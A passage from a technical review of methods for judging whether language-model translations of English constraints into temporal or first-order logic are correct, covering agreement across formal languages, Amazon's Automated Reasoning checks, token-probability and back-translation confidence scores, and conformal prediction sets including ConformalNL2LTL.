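Dai and colleagues tested the method on 161 tasks from HumanEval+, a set of Python problems, and 175 harder ones from LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if it allowed the outputs of a reference program and rejected those of buggy versions. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was higher than with the strongest alternative, by a relative 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, averaged over three model settings. The largest gain came from GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, where the share rose from 26.4% to 50.4%, so about half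 of the accepted specifications were still wrong.

Much of the gain may come from abstaining. The method accepted a specification for 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for voting. The voting baseline always accepted the largest group, however small. A fairer baseline would have required a minimum number of votes, set high enough to make its acceptance rate equally low.

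Direct evidence shows that specifications shared errors modestly less often across contrapuntal languages than within a single language. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications had the same meaning 25.2% of the time in a single language and 21.9% of the time across contrapuntal languages. On LiveCodeBench, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

To see what parts of the method contribute, Dai and colleagues ran an ablation in which they built each language from a random half of the seeds and dropped the requirements on expressiveness and tree shape. The share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15%, or by 34.5% when every task counted equally, so using two arbitrary languages is not enough. Because the ablation removed several things at once, it cannot separate the effect of tree shape from that of giving both languages all the seeds.

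Changing the formal language can also reveal an ambiguity that repeated sampling in one language hides. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but the correct answer is unspecified when the word to be rotated is empty. In ordinary logic, 13 of 22 valid specifications required the answer "true" in that case, and 2 shared the reading that required "false". In one contrapuntal language, 8 of 10 required "false", and in the other, all 10 required "true". Sampling in any one of these languages would have suggested high confidence.

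### Carrying the idea to temporal logic

Dai and colleagues tested first-order specifications of programs, which relate inputs to outputs and have no temporal operators. For LTL, Spot could replace the solver. This would probably make the last step more reliable, because equivalence of LTL formulas is decidable. In the original method, unresolved comparisons, mostly timeouts, accounted for 17.6% of failures.

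Building the languages would be harder because one-sentence constraints are short. The tree for ¬r W a has four nodes and can be cut in only eight ways, which produce five different shapes. With so little to rearrange, the model might easily carry a mistake from one language to the other.

A pair of languages designed by hand might work better. One could use the usual forward-looking operators, and the other could use past operators such as O p ("once", meaning p holds now or held at an earlier step). The refund constraint is ¬r W a in the forward language and, equivalently, G(r → O a) in the backward one. A model that confuses U with W in the forward language could repeat the error in the backward one only by adding a separate requirement that an approval occurs. This pairing is untested, and it would need a checker that handles past operators. It also would not catch a proposition attached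 to the wrong tool call if both languages used the same definitions of r and a.

A program that contains no language model can also provide the second opinion. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence in first-order logic. A solver then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The program certifies the formula if it matches a reading, rejects it only after searching every reading without finding a match, and abstains otherwise. Clark and Katz report near-perfect accuracy when the program does not abstain.

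A grammar is unlikely to have the same biases as a language model, but it can only check constructions that its developers have defined. A temporal version would need rules for words such as "before" and "until", and its developers would have to decide when to translate each word with U and when with W.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

One commercial service already compares several translations before accepting any. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced the general release of the service, which checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. The announcement advertises mathematically rigorous guarantees. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, these guarantees cover the logical proof, but the translation into logic may contain errors.

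Language models first turn the policy document into formal rules, which the customer can inspect and edit. When the chatbot answers a question, several models independently translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. For example, the premises might be that an employee works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the conclusion might be that the employee can take parental leave. A solver compares the translations and computes a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the service returns up to two competing readings, with scenarios that show how they differ. Otherwise, it checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.

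The documentation describes the score as the share of models whose translations are equivalent. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives a slightly more lenient algorithm. It counts a translation as support if it implies "if the premises hold, so does the conclusion" without contradicting the premises, even if it makes a stronger statement. By default, all three translations must support a claim.

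An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each, giving 1,689 decisions. The acceptance rate and joint risk in this table refer to answers the service approved as valid.

| | One translation | Two of three agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 317 | 191 | 169 |
| Wrong approvals | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 20.4% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
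| Joint risk | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Error rate among approved answers | 7.8% | 6.8% | 5.6% |

AWS advertises soundness above 99%, which in this test means a joint risk below 1%. Requiring full agreement met that target, mainly because the service approved about half as many answers. If the service had withheld approvals at random until 179 remained, about 14 of those would have been wrong, compared with 10 under full agreement. With counts this small, chance could explain the difference. Requiring full agreement also reduced the share of valid answers that the service approved, from 28.0% with one translation to 14.9%.

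The test probably understates how well agreement detects translation errors. The method compares only translations of the question and answer, and all three translations rely on the same formal policy. A wrong rule in that policy can lead to a wrong approval even when every translation is correct. Nobody had corrected the policies in this test. In a smaller study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human editing reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20, although the editors had already run some of the tests.

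The service does not apply its three-way vote to the policy rules. This gap is important for someone who wants to enforce constraints on an agent, because the policy rules correspond to the constraint. The service's logic also has no temporal operators, and An and colleagues list implicit temporal scoping among the causes of incorrect formalizations. To express the refund constraint, a customer would have to define a variable such as "a manager approved before the refund" and rely on the language models to set it correctly from the text.

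## Token probabilities and back-translation as measures of confidence

Agreement scores need several translations of the same constraint, but a confidence score can also come from a single formula. One method uses the probabilities the model gave the formula's tokens. Another, back-translation, turns the formula back into English so that a second model can compare the result with the original sentence.

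### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that 80% of all formulas scored 0.8 are correct. It ranks well if correct formulas usually score higher than incorrect ones, which AUROC measures. A score can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an operator sorts translations with known reference formulas into bins by score, takes the gap between the mean score and the share that are right in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Here is an example with 100 translations:

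| Mean score in bin | Translations | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.105, and the score is overconfident in every bin. If all translations in a bin have the same score, AUROC is 0.69. If the operator relabels the three scores as 0.84, 0.70 and 0.45, ECE drops to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.69 because the order is the same. Giving all 100 formulas a score of 0.72, the overall share of correct formulas, also brings ECE to zero, but AUROC falls to 0.5 and the score is useless for choosing which formulas to withhold.

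Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. Platt scaling replaces a score s with σ(w₀ + w₁ · log(s/(1−s))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and fits the two weights on calibration data. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests it on text-to-SQL, the task of translating questions into database queries. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.416 to 0.044 on one dataset and left AUROC at 0.712. Such rescaling can't fix a score that ranks badly. Ranking therefore matters more for deciding what to withhold, while calibration matters if a person reads the score as a probability.

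### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole formula y, given the prompt x, is the product of its token probabilities:

P(y | x) = ∏ P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

If the four tokens of ¬r W a have probabilities 0.98, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99, the formula has probability 0.67. Almost all of the doubt comes from the choice of W.

The product of the token probabilities has two flaws as a confidence score. The first is that it splits the probability of a meaning among equivalent formulas. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to ¬r W a, 0.25 to (¬r U a) ∨ G ¬r, 0.10 to ¬(¬a U (r ∧ ¬a)) and 0.25 to ¬r U a. The first three are equivalent, so their meaning has probability 0.75, but ¬r W a scores only 0.40. A different constraint with only one natural formula, of probability 0.50, would score higher even though its meaning is less probable.

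The product also gives shorter formulas higher scores. If every token has probability 0.95, a formula of 5 tokens scores 0.77 and one of 25 tokens scores 0.28. Averaging the token probabilities removes this effect but can hide one uncertain token. If 24 tokens have probability 0.99 and one operator has probability 0.55, the average is still 0.97. Taking the lowest token probability would give 0.55.

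*Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023), an early study of models that translate English into programs, compared the lowest token probability with the average as measures of confidence. For a fine-tuned BART-large model, the lowest was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 against 0.169 for the average. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) uses a similar rule, scoring each query by its most uncertain token.

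The models in the 2023 study, all small by current standards, were fairly well calibrated on requests to a digital assistant but overconfident on SQL. The much smaller size of the SQL datasets explained little of this difference. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme cut the assistant data to the same size, token-level ECE rose from 0.013 to 0.024, still well below the 0.076 on SQL. Some of the overconfidence came from grading by string comparison, which marked a query wrong if it had single quotation marks where the reference had double ones. A model looked better calibrated when the researchers ran the queries and compared the results. Grading LTL formulas by string comparison would distort calibration in the same way.

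Newer text-to-SQL results show the effect of query length. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, tested several scores on Spider, where most queries are short, and on BIRD, where most are long. For GPT-4o-mini, the product had a higher AUROC than the average on Spider (0.772 against 0.684) but a lower one on BIRD (0.724 against 0.752).

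They then designed a score around SQL's syntax. It skips tokens that cannot affect correctness, such as formatting, and adds up the probabilities of interchangeable spellings, such as "!=" and "<>". Its better version reached 0.799 on Spider and 0.831 on BIRD, compared with 0.718 and 0.763 for agreement among the results of sampled queries. Most of the gain came from skipping irrelevant tokens, while merging synonyms or equivalent expressions added less than 1% each. Merging might matter more in temporal logic, but it would be harder token by token because the three spellings of ¬r W a differ in their overall structure. It would require grouping complete formulas with an equivalence checker and adding up the probabilities within each group.

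Token probabilities may also be less informative for models that reason at length before answering. Such a model can choose between U and W in its reasoning and then copy the result into its answer. Every token of the formula would then have a probability near one, even if the choice had been close.

### Stated confidence

An operator can also ask the model how confident it is. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey from November, still lists this among the current methods, but the evidence for it is poor. When Entezari Maleki and colleagues asked four models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with each query, AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.58, and ECE on BIRD was above 0.5 for all four. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and showing the model the query's results raised AUROC to 0.63 at best, and a new constraint has no such results to show. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.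 Newer ones may do better on temporal logic, but an operator should measure that before relying on their stated confidence.

### Scores based on grammar

A confidence score can use the parts of a formula or query. Liu and colleagues sampled 20 queries per question and counted how often each clause of the chosen query appeared among them. Combining these frequencies with the query's probability raised AUROC from 0.712 to 0.748 for Llama 3.1 8B on Spider, and by 0.04 to 0.06 in three other tests. A version for temporal logic could count subformulas, which would also show the operator which part of a formula is doubtful.

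*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied a related idea to SMT-LIB, the standard input language for logic solvers such as Z3. Five models translated reasoning questions into solver programs, and a program counted as right if the solver's answer was right. Only DeepSeek-V3 provided token probabilities. The entropy of its tokens was a weak signal of whether a program was right, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.70 on four datasets.

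Their alternative is to measure how much the programs vary in structure. A grammar lists the rules for building a program, for example that a formula can consist of two formulas joined by "and". The method parses the sampled programs and, at each choice point where several rules could apply, counts how often each rule is chosen. It then computes an entropy for each choice point from the rules' shares, using the same formula as semantic entropy. Grammar entropy is the average over all choice points, weighted by how often each one occurs. If the main operator is W in seven of ten LTL formulas and U in three, that choice has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Because the measure depends only on form, it also rises when equivalent formulas are written differently.

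Ganguly and colleagues' main result is an AUROC of 0.93 for o3-mini on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems that state all their premises. That figure is almost certainly based on a single wrong program. Before any abstention, 1.06% of the programs were wrong, which is 1 in 94. An AUROC of 0.9301 is 86.5/93, the value that results if the wrong program is rated more doubtful than 86 of the 93 correct ones and ties with another. Ganguly and colleagues also report that selective checking cut errors by 14 to 100%. The 100% comes from this same test, where withholding the most doubtful 10% of programs removed the one wrong program.

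The 14% reduction in errors comes from a weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, on the same dataset. Grammar entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54 there. A trained combination of many signals reached 0.76, and withholding 5% of the programs lowered the error rate from 18.7% to 16.0%. On questions that require general knowledge, grammar entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 for o3-mini and 0.71 for DeepSeek-V3, and these results are probably a better guide to how well it works. The o3-mini result on ProofWriter shows that a score can rank programs well and still be poorly calibrated, since the score with an AUROC of 0.93 had an ECE of 0.44.

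### Back-translation

None of these scores compares the formula with the constraint. Back-translation does, and it needs no access to the translator's internals. The version that Wang and colleagues tested for STL and LTL has three steps:

1. GPT-5.2 turns the formula into one English sentence. Its prompt tells it to keep every number and to add or drop no conditions.
2. A judge model, GPT-5.4, compares this sentence with the original constraint and gives a rating from 0 to 100 for each of logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning.
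3. The program divides the average rating by 100 and subtracts it from one to get a doubt score. A formula that does not parse gets the maximum doubt of 1.

In one of their examples, the instruction is that if prop_1 holds then prop_2 does, and that "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The reference formula is G(prop_1 → G[3,12] prop_2), so each time prop_1 holds, prop_2 must hold from 3 to 12 time units later. The translator wrote G[3,12](prop_1 → prop_2), which attaches the interval to the outer operator instead of the inner one. If prop_1 holds only at time 20, the reference requires prop_2 from time 23 to time 32, while the translation doesn't require prop_2 at any time.

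The back-translation put the interval first: between 3 and 12 time units from now, prop_2 must hold whenever prop_1 does. The judge gave 95 for logical structure, 70 for operators, 40 for time constraints and 68 overall, so the doubt score was 0.318 and the system withheld the formula. An accepted translation had a doubt score of 0.045. The English instruction is clumsy, and a person might well read it the way the translator did, so the low rating reflects a difference in wording as much as a clear mistake.

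A back-translation can also hide an error. A precise back-translation of ¬r U a is "no refund is issued until a manager approves, and a manager must eventually approve", which shows the judge the extra requirement. If the model writes only "no refund is issued until a manager approves", the judge can't distinguish the formula from ¬r W a. This omission is especially likely when one model translates in both directions, as GPT-5.2 did for STL and LTL. A model that treats U as W will make the same mistake both times, so its back-translation will match the original English.

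The back-translator should not see the original constraint, or it may repeat the constraint instead of describing the formula. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages for program verification and mathematical proof. When the back-translator saw the requirement, the share of wrong statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

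They also tested whether back-translation works better than showing a judge the requirement and the formal statement together. They scored each method by averaging the share of correct statements it accepted and the share of wrong ones it caught. Back-translation raised this average by 8.2 to 9.8 points, or by 4.2 to 6.0 when the direct judge's prompt included the same list of harmless rewrites. Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer correct statements. On statements in the proof language Lean, the share of wrong ones caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. That would be a bad tradeoff for an enforced constraint, where a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary review.

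Stronger judges gained less. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a variant of the method that also showed the judge the formal statement did about as well as direct judging with the same list. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study of Lean statements in which back-translation did clearly worse than direct judging. In their own test, many of the wrong statements were simple negations of the right ones, and a negation is easier to notice than a misplaced interval.

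### Combining back-translation with agreement

Wang and colleagues compared back-translation with their agreement score and several alternatives on the same translations. The combined score is the plain average of the agreement and back-translation scores. The table gives AUROC over all difficulty tiers.

| Score | STL | LTL | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five samples | 0.655 | 0.606 | 0.867 |
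| Back-translation, four ratings | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.871 |
| Direct judge, four ratings | 0.630 | 0.651 | 0.892 |
| Judge with a single question | 0.635 | 0.644 | 0.863 |
| Mean of the three judge scores | 0.656 | 0.674 | 0.915 |
| Word-meaning similarity (embeddings) | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.662 |
| Agreement and back-translation combined | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.920 |

The combination does best in all three languages, although on STL and LTL it still ranks a wrong translation as safer than a right one in almost 30% of pairs. Weights between 0.3 and 0.7 also worked well, so its advantage does not depend on equal weights.

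The two scores complement each other because back-translation checks the formula that the system would return, so it can catch a mistake that all five samples share and agreement misses. For example, if a translator wrongly writes ¬r U a five times and the back-translation score is 0.30, agreement gives a doubt of 0 and the combined score, which is the average of the two, is 0.15. A correct formula for another constraint, with full agreement and a back-translation score of 0.04, has a combined score of 0.02. The average therefore separates two cases that would be tied on agreement alone.

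Among STL constraints on which all samples agreed, back-translation detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.600, only slightly better than chance. Mistakes in this group were repeated in every sample, and they are the ones an operator most needs to find.

Averaging three judge scores helped little on STL, raising AUROC from 0.635 to 0.656, and on LTL it did worse than back-translation alone. All three scores depend on a language model's reading of the same sentence, and probably on the same judge model, so they tend to miss the same errors. On SpaTiaL, however, the three-judge average nearly matched the combined score.

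### Why short constraints were hardest

Back-translation had an AUROC of 0.558 on LTL sentences with at most two propositions and 0.803 on sentences with four or more. The combined score had AUROCs of 0.580 and 0.812 on the same two groups. The lower values on short sentences may be surprising, because a short sentence gives the judge less to compare.

This is because nearly all errors in the short sentences were confused operators or wrong scope, and English is often ambiguous about both. For example, "if p, then q until r" could describe either p → (q U r) or (p → q) U r. If p is false at the start and r never comes, the first formula is satisfied, while the second may be violated. A judge who reads only the English sentence cannot tell which formula produced it. Agreement between repeated translations does not help much either, because the translator tends to choose the same grouping each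 time.

The share of errors that involved connectives such as "and" and "or" rose from 7.0% to 25.0% as the number of propositions in a sentence grew. A wrong connective usually changes a word in the back-translation, so the judge can detect it.

This is a problem for business rules, which are often short. The refund constraint, with two propositions and one temporal operator, is in the tier where every score did worst. A more explicit back-translation might help. The program could list short sequences of events that ¬r U a allows and forbids, including the one in which nothing happens, instead of paraphrasing the formula. The judge could then compare those sequences with the constraint.

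## Conformal prediction sets over candidate formulas

The scores described so far rank translations by doubt, but an operator still has to decide how much doubt to tolerate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this threshold using calibration data, which here are constraints with known reference formulas. In its usual form, it gives each new constraint a prediction set of candidate formulas that contains the correct one with a probability the operator chooses. This guarantee holds for any translator and any score, though a score that ranks formulas badly leads to larger sets.

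### Building a set from sampled frequencies

Split conformal prediction, the simplest version, uses calibration data that played no part in training the translator or writing its prompt. Let n be the number of calibration constraints, and let α be the share of new constraints for which the set may miss the correct formula. The method has four steps:

1. Sample several translations of each calibration constraint and group the equivalent ones.
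2. Give the constraint a score of 1 − f, where f is the share of its samples that are equivalent to the reference formula.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Sample translations of a new constraint in the same way, and keep every candidate whose frequency is at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration constraints and α = 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every candidate with a frequency of at least 0.3. Suppose ten translations of the refund constraint include ¬r W a six times, ¬r U a three times and G(r → F a) once. The frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the set contains the first two formulas.

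The same samples would give a different set if the translator had done better or worse on the calibration constraints:

| 90th smallest score | Lowest frequency kept | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | empty |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | ¬r W a |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | ¬r W a, ¬r U a |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | all three candidates |
| 1.0 | 0 | every formula in the language |

An empty set means that every candidate appeared less often than the correct formula did for 90 of the calibration constraints. An operator can treat that as a reason to withhold the translation.

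The method also needs enough calibration data. With eight calibration constraints and α = 0.1, k rounds up to 9, and there is no ninth score to use as a threshold. An α of 0.1 requires at least 9 constraints, and an α of 0.01 requires at least 99.

### Why the set usually contains the correct formula

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new constraint in with the calibration constraints would not change their joint probability. Mouzouni gives a short version of the proof for sets built from repeated samples. With 99 calibration constraints, it works as follows.

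If the new constraint also had a known reference formula, it would have a score too, making 100 scores in total. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100. When it is, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the threshold q, which is the 90th smallest calibration score. The correct formula then has a frequency of at least 1 − q and belongs to the set.

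Tied scores can only raise coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct formula. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). The proof makes no assumption about how good the translator is, since a bad translator produces high calibration scores and so gets a looser threshold.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and new constraints. With 99 calibration constraints and few ties, the coverage from a single calibration set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

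Coverage is also an average over sets of every size, so it does not apply separately to sets that contain a single formula. Suppose coverage is exactly 90% on 100 new constraints, of which 60 get a single formula and 40 get a larger set. If all ten sets that omit the correct formula are among the 60, one in six of the single formulas is wrong.

Wang and colleagues showed that a conformal threshold with high coverage can still accept many wrong formulas. They applied the conformal quantile rule to their own doubt score and accepted each formula that fell within the threshold. At α = 0.1, they accepted a wrong formula for between 32.6% and 37.3% of all STL constraints, depending on difficulty. In the hardest tier, this joint risk fell from 48.5% at α = 0.05 to 18.3% at α = 0.30. A smaller α requires higher coverage and therefore a looser threshold, so an operator who chose a small α to be careful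 would have accepted more wrong formulas.

Another objection is that a planner can execute only one formula, so a set of candidates is of little use to it. A monitor has the same problem unless it enforces several formulas at once.

### When the translator never samples the correct formula

A temporal logic has infinitely many formulas, so a prediction set can include only those the translator writes, whereas an image classifier with ten labels can always fall back on a set of all ten. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) notes two resulting problems for generated outputs in general. Correct outputs may exist outside the sample, and several different outputs may be equally correct. For LTL, an equivalence checker solves the second problem, but it cannot supply a formula that the translator never wrote.

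If the correct formula is missing from the samples for a calibration constraint, its frequency is 0 and the score is 1. With 99 calibration constraints and α = 0.1, ten such cases are enough to make the 90th smallest score equal to 1. The set then keeps every formula with a frequency of at least 0, which is every formula in the language, so the guarantee still holds but the set is useless. In general, this happens once the share of calibration constraints with no correct sample exceeds roughly α.

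Current translators can easily fail to produce the correct formula in any of their samples. In tests by Wang and colleagues, all five of GPT-5.2's samples agreed on a wrong formula for about 28% of STL constraints. No useful prediction set built from those samples could have reached coverage above about 72%.

In practice, a program can list only the formulas it has sampled, so coverage falls short of the target. Mouzouni measured the shortfall for GPT-4.1 on other tasks, using the rank of the correct answer among the samples as the score instead of its frequency. With a target of 90%, coverage was 83.8% on a set of multiple-choice exam questions and 70.7% on a set of programming problems. Almost all of the shortfall came from questions for which the model produced no correct answer in 20 attempts, which made up 15.2% of the exam questions and 26.8% of the programming problems. On the rest,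 coverage was 98.8% and 96.7%.

### Calibrating when to stop sampling

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch et al., 2023) calibrates the sampling procedure instead of setting a cutoff over all possible outputs. The procedure draws one output at a time and adds it to a set unless its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to an output already in the set. After each addition, it computes a confidence score for the whole set and stops once that score is high enough. Calibration chooses the thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping. For formulas, an equivalence check could replace the similarity measure.

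The number of samples needed depends on how likely each one is to be correct. Suppose, as a simplification, that the samples are independent. If each is correct with probability 0.6, three samples contain at least one correct formula with a probability above 90%. If each is correct with probability 0.3, passing 90% takes seven samples. Real constraints differ in difficulty, and nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the program has to use the samples themselves to estimate when it has enough.

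To choose the thresholds, Quach and colleagues try many combinations on the calibration data and count how often each one produces a set with no acceptable output. They then use a binomial test to check whether the count is too low to be explained by chance. With one combination and 200 calibration items, at most 12 misses (6%) would establish, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is no higher than 10%. Testing many combinations requires a correction, because one of them could pass by chance.

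This gives a slightly different guarantee from split conformal prediction. The operator picks a maximum miss rate and a failure probability, such as 10% and 5%. With a probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration data, the resulting procedure misses on at most 10% of new inputs. Split conformal prediction guarantees only that the miss rate averaged over calibration sets stays within the chosen limit.

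The guarantee also holds with an imperfect grader, as long as the grader never accepts a wrong output. If it sometimes rejects a correct one, the sets become larger than necessary, but the miss rate stays within the limit. A limited equivalence checker, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would therefore not invalidate the guarantee.

Calibrated stopping does not help when the translator never writes a correct formula. The program needs a maximum number of samples, which was 20 in the experiments. If 15% of constraints have no correct formula among 20 samples, no choice of thresholds can bring the miss rate down to 10%. The calibration will then almost certainly find no valid combination of thresholds, and the method will return nothing for the whole task. This is still more useful to an operator than a set containing every formula, because it shows before deployment that the target is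 out of reach. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that other researchers have since calibrated rules for when a reasoning model should stop thinking or when a system should reject an agent's run.

Another option is to add an "everything else" label for all outputs the model has not produced. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, give this label a score of 2 − u, where u is the estimated probability that the correct output is missing from the samples. They estimate u as the share of samples whose answer appears only once, as in the small-sample correction described earlier. Sampled answers score at most 1 and the label scores at least 1, so the label enters a set only when the threshold is at least 1 and the input's u is high enough.

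Suppose the threshold is 1.6. If five of ten translations have a meaning that no other translation shares, u is 0.5, the "everything else" label scores 1.5, and the set includes it. If only one of the ten does, the label scores 1.9, and the set excludes it. The threshold therefore no longer has to admit everything for every constraint. A set that includes "everything else" is effectively an abstention, because the operator learns from it that the right formula may not be on the list.

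On grade-school math problems with a target of 95%, 16% of the sets included the label. When Noorani and colleagues added the label to conformal language modeling, using the same average number of queries, 70% of the sets included it. They also let the number of samples vary between problems, which contributed to the gain.

This approach works less well if the translator makes the same mistake every time. When all ten samples agree on ¬r U a, no meaning appears only once, so u is 0. The label then gets the highest possible score, 2, and the set is least likely to include it.

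### ConformalNL2LTL

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds prediction sets for individual symbols instead of complete formulas. Its translator writes one operator or proposition at a time and checks its confidence at every step. Ten samples are more likely to include the correct next symbol than the correct complete formula, because there are far fewer plausible symbols.

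The system uses two language models, GPT-4o as the primary model and DeepSeek v3 as an auxiliary one, and can also ask a user for help. The input is an English task for a robot and a list of the robot's skills. Each step works as follows:

1. The program sends the primary model the task, the rules for writing symbols and the formula so far, and asks for the next symbol. It does this m = 10 times.
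2. It discards invalid responses, merges propositions that mean the same thing, and computes the frequency of each remaining response.
3. It keeps the responses whose frequency is at least 1 − q, where q is the calibrated threshold.
4. If exactly one response remains, the program adds it to the formula. If none remains, the translation fails.
5. If several remain, the program queries the auxiliary model in the same way and keeps only the responses that are in both models' sets.
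6. If exactly one response is in both sets, the program adds it. If there are several, the user chooses one. If there are none, or if the user sees that the correct one is missing, the translation fails.

The program repeats these steps until it adds a special symbol that marks the end of the formula.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to pick up a red box and put it in storage. Of five responses, two name the red box, one names a red package, one names a green bottle, and one is malformed. The program discards the malformed response, leaving frequencies of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. It then merges "box" and "package" because a similarity measure treats them as the same object, so the red box ends up with 0.75 and the green bottle with 0.25. Objects with different identifying numbers, such as "box 1" and "package 2", stay separate.

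Suppose the system is translating the refund constraint, has already written ¬r, and may use both U and W. The threshold q is 0.7, so a response needs a frequency of at least 0.3 to be included in a model's set. The primary model returns W six times and U four times, so its set contains both. The auxiliary model returns W eight times and U twice, so its set contains only W. Since W is the only symbol in both sets, the program adds it without asking the user. If the auxiliary model had returned W seven times and U three times, both sets would have contained both symbols, and the user would have had to choose between them.

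If the primary model incorrectly returns U all ten times, the program adds U without consulting the auxiliary model or the user, so neither can correct the error.

### Why the guarantee covers the whole formula

An operator who calibrated each step separately would have to divide the allowed error among the steps. If ten steps were each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the complete formula would be right only 60% of the time. The steps are also not exchangeable, because the prompt at each step includes the symbols chosen before it.

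Sundarsingh and colleagues avoid both problems by treating a whole translation as a single calibration item. They go through the correct formula symbol by symbol, always showing the models the correct beginning, and record how often each model produces the correct next symbol. The lowest of these frequencies determines the score. For the refund constraint, the frequencies might be:

| Step | Correct symbol | Primary model | Auxiliary model |
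|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | r | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | W | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | a | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | end | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The lowest frequency is 0.6, so the score is 0.4. If a model never produces the correct symbol at some step, the researchers enter it by hand with a frequency of 0, so the score is 1. The threshold q is again the k-th smallest calibration score.

As before, the score of a new task is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, even the lowest frequency is at least 1 − q, so the correct symbol passes the cutoff at every step for both models. At the first step, the correct symbol is therefore in the primary model's set. If it is the only one there, the program adds it. Otherwise, it is also in the auxiliary model's set, and either the program adds it or the user selects it from the symbols that both sets share. The second prompt then contains a correct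 beginning, just as in calibration. The same reasoning applies to the second step and every later one, so the whole formula is correct.

The method guarantees that, on average over new tasks and calibration sets, at least a fraction 1 − α of translations are correct, including those a user helped complete. This guarantee assumes that the user always picks the correct symbol when it is on the list, which people may not do. It also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, and success rates fell well below their targets when they did not.

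The 95% target is for the overall success rate and does not give each formula a 95% chance of being correct. The test set had 805 tasks with at most four propositions and 195 with more. If the system got all 805 right, it could fail on a quarter of the harder ones and still reach 95% overall. The guarantee also does not distinguish formulas that needed help from those the program completed alone.

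A translation also counts as correct only if it matches the reading chosen by whoever wrote the reference formulas. In one task, the robot must avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" an object from a house to an office. This could mean that the delivery may begin at any time, or only after the robot has reached street 4. The researchers chose the first reading for the reference formula and counted the second as wrong. An operator who reads such sentences differently would get a lower success rate than the one stated.

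Equivalent formulas complicate the proof because they can begin with different symbols. During calibration, the researchers follow the correct symbol that the primary model produces most often at each step, and the guarantee applies to the resulting formula. When the list contains several correct symbols, the user has to choose the most frequent one.

The proof also has a gap when the threshold reaches 1. In theory, the set then contains every possible response, but the program builds its sets only from sampled responses, so the correct one can still be missing. A task scores 1 if either model never produces some correct symbol. With 200 calibration tasks, the threshold for a 99% target is the 199th smallest score, so two such tasks are enough to raise it to 1, compared with ten for a 95% target.

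### Results on robot tasks

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 robot tasks written in English, with reference formulas. The robot could move to a place, pick up an object, put it down and take a picture. In each trial, they drew 200 tasks for calibration and 20 for testing, and checked the resulting formulas by hand. They ran ten trials for each target, with and without the auxiliary model.

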